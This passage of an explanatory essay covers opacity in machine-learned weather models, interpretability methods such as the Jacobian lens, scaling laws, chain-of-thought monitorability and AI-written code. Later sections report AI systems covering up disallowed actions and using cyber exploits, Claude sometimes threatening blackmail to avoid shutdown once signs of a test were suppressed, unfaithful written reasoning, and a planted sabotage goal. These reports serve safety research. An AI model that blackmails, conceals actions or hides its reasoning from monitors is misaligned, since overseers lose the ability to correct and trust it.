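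The advantage shrinks for forecasts further ahead. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) describes a competition in which 42 teams used machine learning to forecast three to four weeks ahead. The teams found it hard to beat climatology, the usual weather for the time of year, and many of the best entries combined machine learning with physical forecasts.

### The removed cyclones

All these scores are averages over weather that mostly resembles the training data. Sun and colleagues tested how a learned model would forecast a storm stronger than any it had trained on. The weather record contains no such storms for a model trained on all of it, so the researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data and then had the model forecast real ones.

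The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger cyclones. One training set left out every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm. This removed a quarter of the data. For a control set of the same size, they deleted samples at random but kept all the strong storms. Two more sets each left out strong storms in only one ocean basin. They trained five networks from different random starting values on each of the five sets, 25 in all. Training each network took about a week on four processors.

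The test covered 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which here meant a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | Never realistically reached the observed strength |
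| Strong storms removed in the western Pacific | Much better there than with none anywhere |
| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic | Much better there than with none anywhere |

The third group of networks, trained without strong storms, badly underestimated Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. These networks forecast that Lee would first weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Networks trained on complete data forecast the rapid strengthening about a day late, but almost all of their forecasts fell below 970 hPa, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. A forecaster relying on the third group would have expected a moderate Category 3 hurricane and would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

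The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the network predicted its strengthening reasonably well for about a day, until the forecast pressure approached 988 hPa, and then predicted almost no further strengthening. If the storm was already stronger than that at the start, the network predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

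Yet the same networks did as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. The fault would not have shown up in the usual scores, just as KataGo's trouble with rings had not shown up in its record against ordinary opponents.

More encouragingly, the networks trained without strong storms in one basin still forecast strengthening for every storm in that basin, often with pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. They had apparently learned something from storms in one ocean that also held in another.

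But they did not learn it from low pressure alone. Even the training set with no strong tropical storms contained many mid-latitude winter storms with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms are driven by contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The tested range of such a model therefore depends on which kinds of storm its training data included, and at what strengths. A forecaster cannot determine that from a list of record values.

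The experiment used one fairly old model. Sun and colleagues expect other models to share the weakness because they learn in the same way, but retraining them would be very expensive. Some of the same researchers also examined how three newer models forecast a real storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. That analysis inspired the cyclone experiment but was published after it. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), they report that 12-hour rainfall around the city reached 60 mm, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted over 50 mm, while FuXi predicted less than 33 mm.

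The training data for GraphCast and AIFS included storms similar to the Dubai storm, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers think the models learned from those storms, and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. This fits the cyclone result, but the evidence is less direct because the researchers did not retrain these models from scratch. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the Dubai storm accurately.

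### Newer cyclone models

Learned models have quickly become better at forecasting cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested several on 178 storms. Google's FGN gave the storm's true positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physical ensemble did for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. However, FGN underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times.

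Google has since reduced that problem by training a model on global weather and a dedicated database of cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the model's path forecasts are as good as those the best global models make a day later, and that it predicts intensity better than specialised physical models. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have adopted it.

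Better forecasts of storms like those in the database do not answer Sun and colleagues' question. Learned models can also make poor forecasts when a storm behaves unusually, even if its strength is not a record. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a Chinese learned model, predicted cyclone paths better than physical models overall but did worse on the few storms that turned abruptly.

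### Tests against physics

Researchers can also ask whether a learned model's atmosphere obeys known laws. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + f × V

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre of the storm and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. A pressure surface joins points with equal air pressure, and it dips towards the centre. For a wind of 50 metres a second, 50 km from the centre and 20 degrees from the equator, the surface has to rise about 5 metres per kilometre outwards.

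Cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this equation, but Sun and colleagues found that those forecast by FourCastNet did not within about 200 km of the centre, even when the network was trained on the complete data. Networks that forecast strong storms well violated the equation about as badly as networks that failed to forecast them. A model can therefore be useful even if its forecasts violate the equation, and forcing them to satisfy it might not improve forecasts of unprecedented storms.

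*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that learned models tend to preserve the balance between air pressure and the weight of the air above, even when they violate other balances. Engineers can also build in simple limits, as ECMWF does to prevent its models from predicting negative rainfall. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that such limits substantially improved precipitation forecasts.

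A more demanding test is to disturb the simulated atmosphere and see how the model responds. Hakim and Masanam did this in 2024 with small, local disturbances unlike anything in the training data, and learned models responded realistically. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports a more extreme test with ocean waves, which started from a patch of swell in an otherwise calm ocean, a state that never occurs in nature. In the model's forecast, the swell travelled and the wind raised new waves, much as theory predicts.

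Larger and longer-lasting changes gave worse results. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) tested several learned models of weather and climate with the sea surface warmed by 2 and then 4 °C. The models' responses differed widely. Some did not produce the extra warming that scientists expect over land, and three underestimated the warming over the ocean. These runs covered more than 45 years, so they are weak evidence about five-day forecasts in a slightly warmer world. Sun and colleagues cite evidence of fairly robust skill in such forecasts.

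Passing such tests does not prove that a model handles the weather correctly. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) shows that a model can satisfy physical rules and still get wrong how one state leads to the next. For example, a model that repeated today's weather every day would keep wind and pressure in balance, but its forecasts would be useless within days.

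A model can also score well while making physical errors. In an earlier version of AIFS, vertical winds were too strong near the top of the atmosphere, and the tropical circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks farther north and south did not form properly. Clare and colleagues report that version 2 fixed this without directly improving the forecast scores. Only someone who knew what the circulation should look like would have noticed the fault.

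### Finding physics inside the models

Some researchers look for explanations in the networks themselves. MacMillan and Ouellette studied GraphCast in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025). Like AlphaZero's network, GraphCast turns its input into long lists of activations, one list for each point on a global mesh. The researchers trained a second program, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list **v** as

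**v** ≈ W**α** + **b**

The columns of W are patterns of activation called features, **α** gives the strength of each feature at that point, and **b** is a constant. The program is limited to a few features at a time, which makes the ones it finds more likely to have a recognisable meaning. Many of them correspond to physical weather phenomena. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) reports similar success with a more flexible version of the method, and *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) searched GraphCast for features related to cyclones.

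These features are evidence that the networks represent more than meaningless correlations, but they are not yet explanations in the sense used here. A forecaster who knows that a feature is active wherever there is a cyclone still does not know how strong a cyclone the model can handle. Autoencoders trained on the same data can also find different features, so a feature may partly reflect the method that found it.

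Experiments on learned models have given meteorologists some ideas about the weather itself. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) supplied four models with perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure during a 60-day forecast and tested whether the other quantities improved. In two models the corrections spread sensibly to the other quantities, even in the tropics, where scientists had long thought this mostly failed. The paper says this confirms a prediction from 1969 that had fallen out of favour. But the other two models behaved very differently, and the result still needs evidence from the real atmosphere because it comes only from models.

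Google's cyclone model predicts intensity well from data much coarser than specialised models use. This suggests that large-scale weather contains more information about a storm's strength than meteorologists had thought. They now have a reason to look for that information, though the model's forecasts don't show what it is.

### Keeping the physical models

Like programs that predict the structure of proteins, learned weather models rely on decades of work done with other methods. ERA5 is the output of a physical model, corrected with observations. AIFS also starts each forecast from an "analysis", an estimate of the current weather that ECMWF makes by combining new observations with a short forecast from a physical model.

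This dependence caused trouble when ECMWF prepared its 2026 upgrade. The new physical model produced a somewhat different analysis, outside the range on which the old AIFS had been tested. When the old AIFS started from it, errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20 per cent. ECMWF trained AIFS further on analyses from the new system, which removed most of the problem. A small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic, probably because the new data included little winter sea ice.

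ECMWF is also trying to do without the physical model. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that trains only on observations from satellites, weather stations, ships, balloons and aircraft. To start a forecast, it steps through the latest 30 hours of observations instead of using an analysis, and it can produce a forecast within minutes of receiving new data. So far it uses only some of the available observations. If it succeeds, learned forecasting may no longer need data from physical models.

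A learned model would still need something to check it against. A physical model has its own errors, but its equations apply to a storm whether or not anyone has recorded one like it. If forecasters had relied only on the networks trained without strong cyclones, they would have had no warning that the forecast for Lee was wrong. A physical forecast of a much stronger storm would have given them a reason to investigate, even if they could not tell at once which forecast was right. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that, according to its title, found that physical models outperform learned ones on record-breaking extremes. A second forecast matters most for these extremes, and climate change is making some of them more likely.

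Researchers also use physical models to check learned ones. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes using a learned model to search for the small disturbances that would grow fastest, and a plan to run the same disturbances in a physical model to see whether they grow there too. Sun and colleagues suggest using physical models to simulate storms stronger than any on record, so that learned models can train on them. A weather service that had shut down its physical model would need outside help to do either.

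A weather service might also discover some uses of a model only after retiring it. In November 2026 the US National Weather Service stopped publishing its text tables of winds and temperatures at flying altitudes because it had retired the older regional model that supplied the data, according to AIN's *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3* (2026). The new regional system is also physics-based rather than AI, but the case shows how a product can depend on a model that its users may never have heard of.

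Neither of the two big services is cutting back its physical models yet. ECMWF's director-general, Florian Pappenberger, writes that the aim is "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine the strengths of both. The new American regional system, which CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, helped to build, forecasts storms in more detail than the models it replaces. Pressure to cut back will come from budgets, because if learned forecasts are better on most days and cost a fraction as much to run, a treasury may ask why it is paying for both. People who can build physical models would be harder to replace than the computers, and the colonoscopy study gives some reason to think that skills fade when a program does the work.

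Few users could ever follow a physical forecast, so they may seem to lose little understanding when a learned model replaces it. A sailor who looks up tomorrow's wind does not know which equations produced the forecast. Even specialists struggle with the whole system. The code of ECMWF's physical model has grown for decades and is so extensive that the centre has built an AI assistant to help people navigate it. Physical forecasts are epistemically opaque, in Humphreys's sense, to everyone.

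For the sailor, this reply is right. People have reason to trust either kind of forecast because of its record, and the learned one often has the better record. But the sailor also benefits from what specialists know about physical models. They can say what each part represents and roughly what changing it will do, although the approximate rules for clouds and storms are less certain than the equations of motion. The IFS had a known weakness in forecasting sudden, heavy local rain, and ECMWF's scientists improved those forecasts in the May 2026 upgrade by working on the model itself. When AIFS began to get temperatures wrong, they trained it on more data.

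## Neural networks: built first, explained later

When ECMWF retrained AIFS to correct its temperature errors, the training adjusted a vast set of numbers, and nobody needed to know which ones had caused the errors. Engineers train all large neural networks this way, including the language models behind chatbots. They can describe exactly how they built a network and print every number in it, but they usually cannot say why it gives a particular answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduces its research on this problem by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

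### What engineers know exactly

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function σ:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The designers choose the architecture, which means the number of units and the connections between them. A computer then sets the weights by gradient descent. It measures the network's error on some examples, works out how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

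new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, a measure of the error, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and predicts 2w when the right answer is 6. If the loss is (6 − 2w)², a starting weight of 1 gives a loss of 16. With η at 0.05, the first step raises the weight to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3. A language model learns by the same rule, but it has billions of weights, and it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text.

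Developers know a network's weights and training rule, and some publish the weights. In 2024 Meta released all 405 billion weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model. But people cannot tell from a full list of weights what the network will do with an unusual input, or from the training rule why it works on examples that were not in its training data.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published a simple demonstration of the second gap in 2017. They trained a network on 50,000 photographs in ten categories. It learned every label and classified about 86 per cent of new photographs correctly. They then gave each training photograph a random label and trained the same network by the same rule. It again learned every label, but did no better than chance on new photographs. The architecture and the training rule therefore allow a network to just memorise its examples. Something about real data leads training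 to weights that also work on new photographs, and the standard theory of the time could not explain what this was.

### Learning opacity

Most philosophers who write about this subject ask what a trained network has learned, but Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, ask about the training. They use "prediction opacity" for ignorance of the real-world patterns that a trained network encodes, and "learning opacity" for a lack of understanding of how its weights change during training. Disclosure does not remove learning opacity, because a designer who can inspect every step of the training may still face it.

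Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, the kind of model that physicists use for anything whose state changes over time. The weights are the state, the training rule moves the system from one state to the next, and the training data are its environment. They identify three properties that make such a system hard to understand:

- Training is sensitive to the starting weights, which the computer usually picks at random. A ball on the ridge of a roof is similar, since a tiny push decides which side it rolls down.
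- Training involves feedback. Each update depends on the current weights and changes the weights on which the next update will depend.
- Training is sensitive to the data, so different examples can send it along a different course.

Networks could not learn as they do without these properties, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is convincing for the exact values of the weights but weaker for the general features of training, which their definition also covers. Those features may follow simple laws even if nobody can explain each weight, just as the pressure of a gas follows a simple law even though nobody can track every molecule.

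Researchers have explained grokking, one of the puzzles on Stein and Raidl's list. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some of the entries missing. After about a thousand steps, one network could reproduce the entries it had seen, but it got the missing ones wrong until it had trained for nearly a million. A year later Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a similar network added numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. It turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using standard trigonometric formulas. This method had been forming gradually long before the network's scores on the missing entries improved. The explanation is nearly complete, but it covers a network that had only one layer and did one kind of sum.

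### The charge of alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, started a public dispute over the lack of theory. He and Benjamin Recht had won an award at the field's main conference for a paper they had written ten years earlier, and in his acceptance speech Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had worked, producing advances in metallurgy, dyes and glass, but alchemists had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought trial and error was good enough for photo-sharing services, but not for systems that affect health care and public debate.

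One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. It makes training faster, and its inventors had said it did this by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the tendency of each layer's inputs to keep changing as earlier layers learn. Rahimi complained that researchers repeated this phrase without evidence that the technique reduced the shift, or that reducing it would help. He wanted simple experiments to explain puzzling results, rather than more contests for the best score.

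Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and had helped develop neural networks since the 1980s, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers had almost always built things, such as the telescope and the steam engine, before theorists understood them. He also called Rahimi's attitude dangerous. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than a decade, even though the networks worked, because other methods had better mathematical guarantees.

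LeCun expected useful machines to come first and theory afterwards. Rahimi expected that people who built important systems without understanding them would be unable to diagnose the failures. Neither man made a dated forecast.

LeCun was right about the machines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, now calls reasoning language models "a rapidly growing part of the economy" (Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*). Some theory has followed. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the accepted account of batch normalisation by adding random noise that made the layers' inputs shift more. The networks still trained quickly, so the account was probably wrong, as Rahimi had suspected, though the technique remained just as useful. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues used a mathematical theory of very wide networks to work out how training settings should change with size. They tuned a model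 with 40 million weights, used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion, and got better results than OpenAI had published for a model of that size. In this case the theory did change practice, because engineers no longer had to repeat an expensive search on the large model.

Rahimi's worry has also come true. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic mentions AI systems using cyber exploits against real people and trying to cover up disallowed actions. The company's researchers have had to work out afterwards what caused such behaviour. LeCun's historical rule is little reassurance, because people cannot tell from it how long an explanation will take or how much harm may occur in the meantime.

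### Scaling laws

Engineers could plan larger networks without a theory because they had measurements. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss of a language model falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and the computing grow. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

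N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The loss, L, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Engineers often convert it to perplexity, which is e^L. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, as though the model had to choose among seven equally likely tokens each time.

Engineers can use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and training data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.99. Hoffmann and his colleagues used a similar amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94. Making the model smaller raised the predicted loss by about 0.03, but the extra data lowered it by about 0.09. Chinchilla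 also did better than Gopher on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

This knowledge is like Smeaton's table of proportions for engine builders. Engineers can use it to decide what to build and predict how well it will perform, but it comes from fitting curves to measurements, and different measurements can change the advice. For a tenfold increase in computing, Kaplan's team had recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team recommended roughly tripling both. They blamed the difference partly on how Kaplan's team had set the step size η during training. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data and got noticeably different constants, including 1.82 instead of 1.69 for the loss that no increase in model size or data can remove.

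Even so, the curves have held over a very wide range, and few engineers' tables could be extrapolated as far. In 2023, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Theorists have derived the curves in several ways but have not agreed on one. On one account, text has a certain number of independent dimensions, and a larger network divides the space they form more finely. On another, a network learns many separate skills, whose frequencies follow a power law, starting with the most common. Both accounts produce a curve of the right shape, so the shape of the curve doesn't show which is correct. Without an accepted derivation, nobody can say where the pattern should end. The formula also predicts only an average error. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss, but it found some of the model's abilities much harder to predict.

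### Tracing one answer

Other researchers, in a field known as interpretability, examine the inside of a trained network to try to work out how it produces its answers. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), for example, researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude completed it with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the researchers wanted to know whether the network had identified the spider as an intermediate step.

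They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which the technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes in detail. At every token, each layer of Claude produces a list of activations **h**. The researchers calculated how a small change in **h** would alter the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand pieces of text:

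J = average of ∂**h**_final/∂**h**

Claude contains a fixed matrix W that turns the final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each row of the product WJ is therefore a pattern of activation that makes a particular token more likely to appear, now or later. The lens compares **h** with all these patterns and lists the words whose patterns match best. Each pattern has a word as its label, unlike the AlphaZero concepts that grandmasters had to learn without names.

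Partway through the layers, the lens showed "spider". This pattern might have accompanied the calculation without contributing to it, so the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant". Claude then answered 6. The researchers had changed only the animal, so a later part of the network must have used the animal to get the number.

In another test, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" while Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The same change worked in all four cases, which suggests that different parts of the network read the country from one shared place. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction of the method on an openly available model.

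The researchers could predict what a change would do, which is what an explanation should allow. But most of the network's activity remained unexplained, because the patterns that the lens can read account for less than a tenth of it. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and the basic lens finds only concepts that a single token can express. When the researchers removed these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, although its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. Even in the spider example, the experiment does not explain how the network got from the mention of webs to the spider, or from the spider to the number 8.

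The tool also needs correction. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add so much noise that they corrupt the average. Their improved lens sorts activations into groups and largely discards those that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps more reliably.

The method has already changed what people can conclude from a test. Researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented office, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never threatened blackmail, but the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before Claude wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with such words and ran the test again, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. Suppressing the patterns may have disturbed other processes, but the result still suggests that Claude's good behaviour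 depended partly on signs that the situation was artificial. The original result therefore applied to a narrower range of situations than it had appeared to.

Research teams have become less ambitious about complete explanations. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting reasoning that a model does not write down. It is also studying models at coarser levels of description. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Nanda had previously led the work that explained the clock-arithmetic network almost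 completely. Both teams have decided that partial explanations are more useful for now, much as engineers did when they studied one loss of heat at a time. Neither team has shown that full explanation is impossible for large models.

### Written reasoning

Many language models also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. These steps look like a ready-made explanation, and anyone can read them without studying matrices or having special access to the network. Pachocki dates OpenAI's first convincing results from training models to reason this way to mid-2023.

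There is good reason to think the text matters. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token. To solve a longer problem, it can write down an intermediate result and use it as input for the next step, which makes the written steps part of the process that produces the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers check these steps for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the ability to do so might not last.

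A model's written reasoning can also leave out what decided its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent, so a reader who relied on the reasoning alone would usually have got the wrong explanation. The questions were easy enough that the models did not need to write out their steps, so written reasoning may be a better guide on harder problems.

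Models now need the written steps less often. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, gives figures from the institute's mathematics tests. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and the jump comes from one model.

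In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models reason better without writing when initial training leaves them with lower perplexity, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without writing. Engineers use scaling laws to reduce perplexity, so if the relationship holds, the most dependable way to improve language models also makes their written reasoning a less complete explanation of their answers.

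In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, and called this good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By November, Wang and colleagues had evidence that later stages of training can increase this control. AISI still considers written reasoning useful, especially for tasks that need a long chain of steps, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

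### Explanations that one model writes about another

A person cannot read everything that a busy model writes, let alone inspect all its activations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual answer, which is to have one advanced model review the actions and reasoning of another. Researchers also use models to explain what happens inside networks. People do not need to understand the explaining model, which is also opaque, if they can test its explanations separately, just as they can check the factors of 8,633 without knowing who found them.

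Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI devised such a test in 2023:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text together with the activations of one unit in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and writes a short explanation, such as "responds to words about films".
2. A separate run of GPT-4 receives only the explanation and predicts how active the unit will be on other passages.
3. A computer compares the predictions with the real activations and gives the explanation a score, with 1 for a perfect match.

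They did this for all 307,200 units of a certain type in GPT-2. Just over a thousand explanations, about a third of one per cent, scored 0.8 or more. Many units respond to several unrelated things, so a short phrase may not be enough to describe them. Even a good score shows only that an explanation predicts when a unit is active, not what the unit contributes to the answer. Jing Huang and colleagues tested that contribution by intervening on the network, as the Claude researchers did with the spider. They found that even GPT-4's most confident explanations contained many errors and were little help in predicting the effects of a change.

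Researchers now also train language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary sentences, as Anthropic reported in December 2025. Fluent answers are easy to believe, so testers need cases where they already know the truth. They can create one by planting a concept. Anthropic reports that when researchers added the "lightning" pattern to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an inserted thought, Claude named lightning, and that the method worked for many other concepts. Testers can also train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether an investigator can find it. The Jacobian lens passed such a test on a model that other researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's response, but it showed nothing similar for an unmodified model.

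Planted cases give testers a correct answer to check against, but they may be easier than natural ones. A goal that researchers deliberately trained into a model may leave a clearer trace than a tendency that arose by accident during ordinary training. Nobody knows the correct answer for these accidental tendencies, so researchers have to test an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do when they change its input or activations.

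## Software written by AI and read by nobody

Language models also write computer programs, which are much easier to inspect than the models themselves because programmers can read the code. But AI now produces code faster than people can study it, so a company may rely on thousands of lines that no employee has read. Nobody can explain such a program yet, though a competent programmer could probably work it out with enough time.

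Reading code may not be enough to understand it, however. Long before language models, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers know things about their program that nobody can recover from its text.

### Naur's theory of programs

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) considered the main product of programmers' work to be their knowledge of the program, which he called their "theory". Programmers who have the theory can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the real world and why they wrote it that way. They can also see how best to change the program when the users' needs change.

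His main example was a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language and run it on a different computer. The second group had the full code with notes, long written discussions of the design, and the first group's advice. Even so, several of their main proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the documents described at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the design. The first group spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over the compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

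In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur wrote that reviving a dead program from its documentation alone was "strictly impossible". He advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

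Naur's evidence, which is the compiler and a system for monitoring factories, does not support so strong a claim. He also wrote that revival is "at best costly" and may produce a theory that does not quite match the code, which is easier to believe. The compiler case does show that capable, well-motivated people can read a program and its documents and still misjudge how to change it.

### Technical debt and old banking code

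In 1992 the American programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing hasty code to borrowing money. The team delivers sooner, but it pays interest in the extra time that every later change takes until someone rewrites the code. If a shortcut saves ten days now but adds half a day to each later change, the saving is gone after twenty changes. Programmers call this technical debt. Zittrain named intellectual debt after it, but the two differ, because even tidy code with no shortcuts can be code that nobody understands.

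Reuters reported in 2017 that about 220 billion lines of COBOL, a language from 1959, were still in use, and that 43 per cent of banking systems were built on it. Many of the people who wrote those systems had retired. Naur's advice to start afresh is expensive to follow at this scale. According to Reuters, Commonwealth Bank of Australia took five years to replace its core system and spent more than a billion Australian dollars.

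In June 2012, technicians at the Royal Bank of Scotland group upgraded the software that managed overnight updates to customers' accounts. When they noticed problems, they uninstalled the upgrade without first testing what that would do. They did not know that the new version was incompatible with the old one. The failure disrupted banking for more than 6.5 million customers in the UK, in some cases for weeks. People could not see correct balances or make payments on time, and some employers could not pay their staff. In 2014 two British regulators fined the group a total of £56 million.

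The case shows that people can run a system every night for years without knowing what will happen when they change it. It does not support Naur's view that the most important knowledge cannot be put into documents, because somebody could have written down the fact the technicians lacked. A trial run would also have revealed it.

### How much code AI writes

AI now writes most of the new code at the largest AI companies. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn. Google's engineers approve this code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own software, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

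Nobody has measured how much of the software industry's code AI writes. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers estimated, on average, that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025.

Companies also publish some figures on how much people still do:

- According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, people remain involved in AI research even though parts of it are becoming automated. About 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About one change in eight needed neither.
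- OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over half of those that AI agents completed successfully in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

These figures do not measure how much of the code anyone reads. A person can develop a program by describing the goal, trying the result and asking for corrections, without opening a file. An engineer can approve a change after only skimming it.

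Reading code carefully is becoming harder as AI writes more of it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude wrote about 80% of it. The company warns that the number of lines overstates the gain in productivity, and it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software their companies released.

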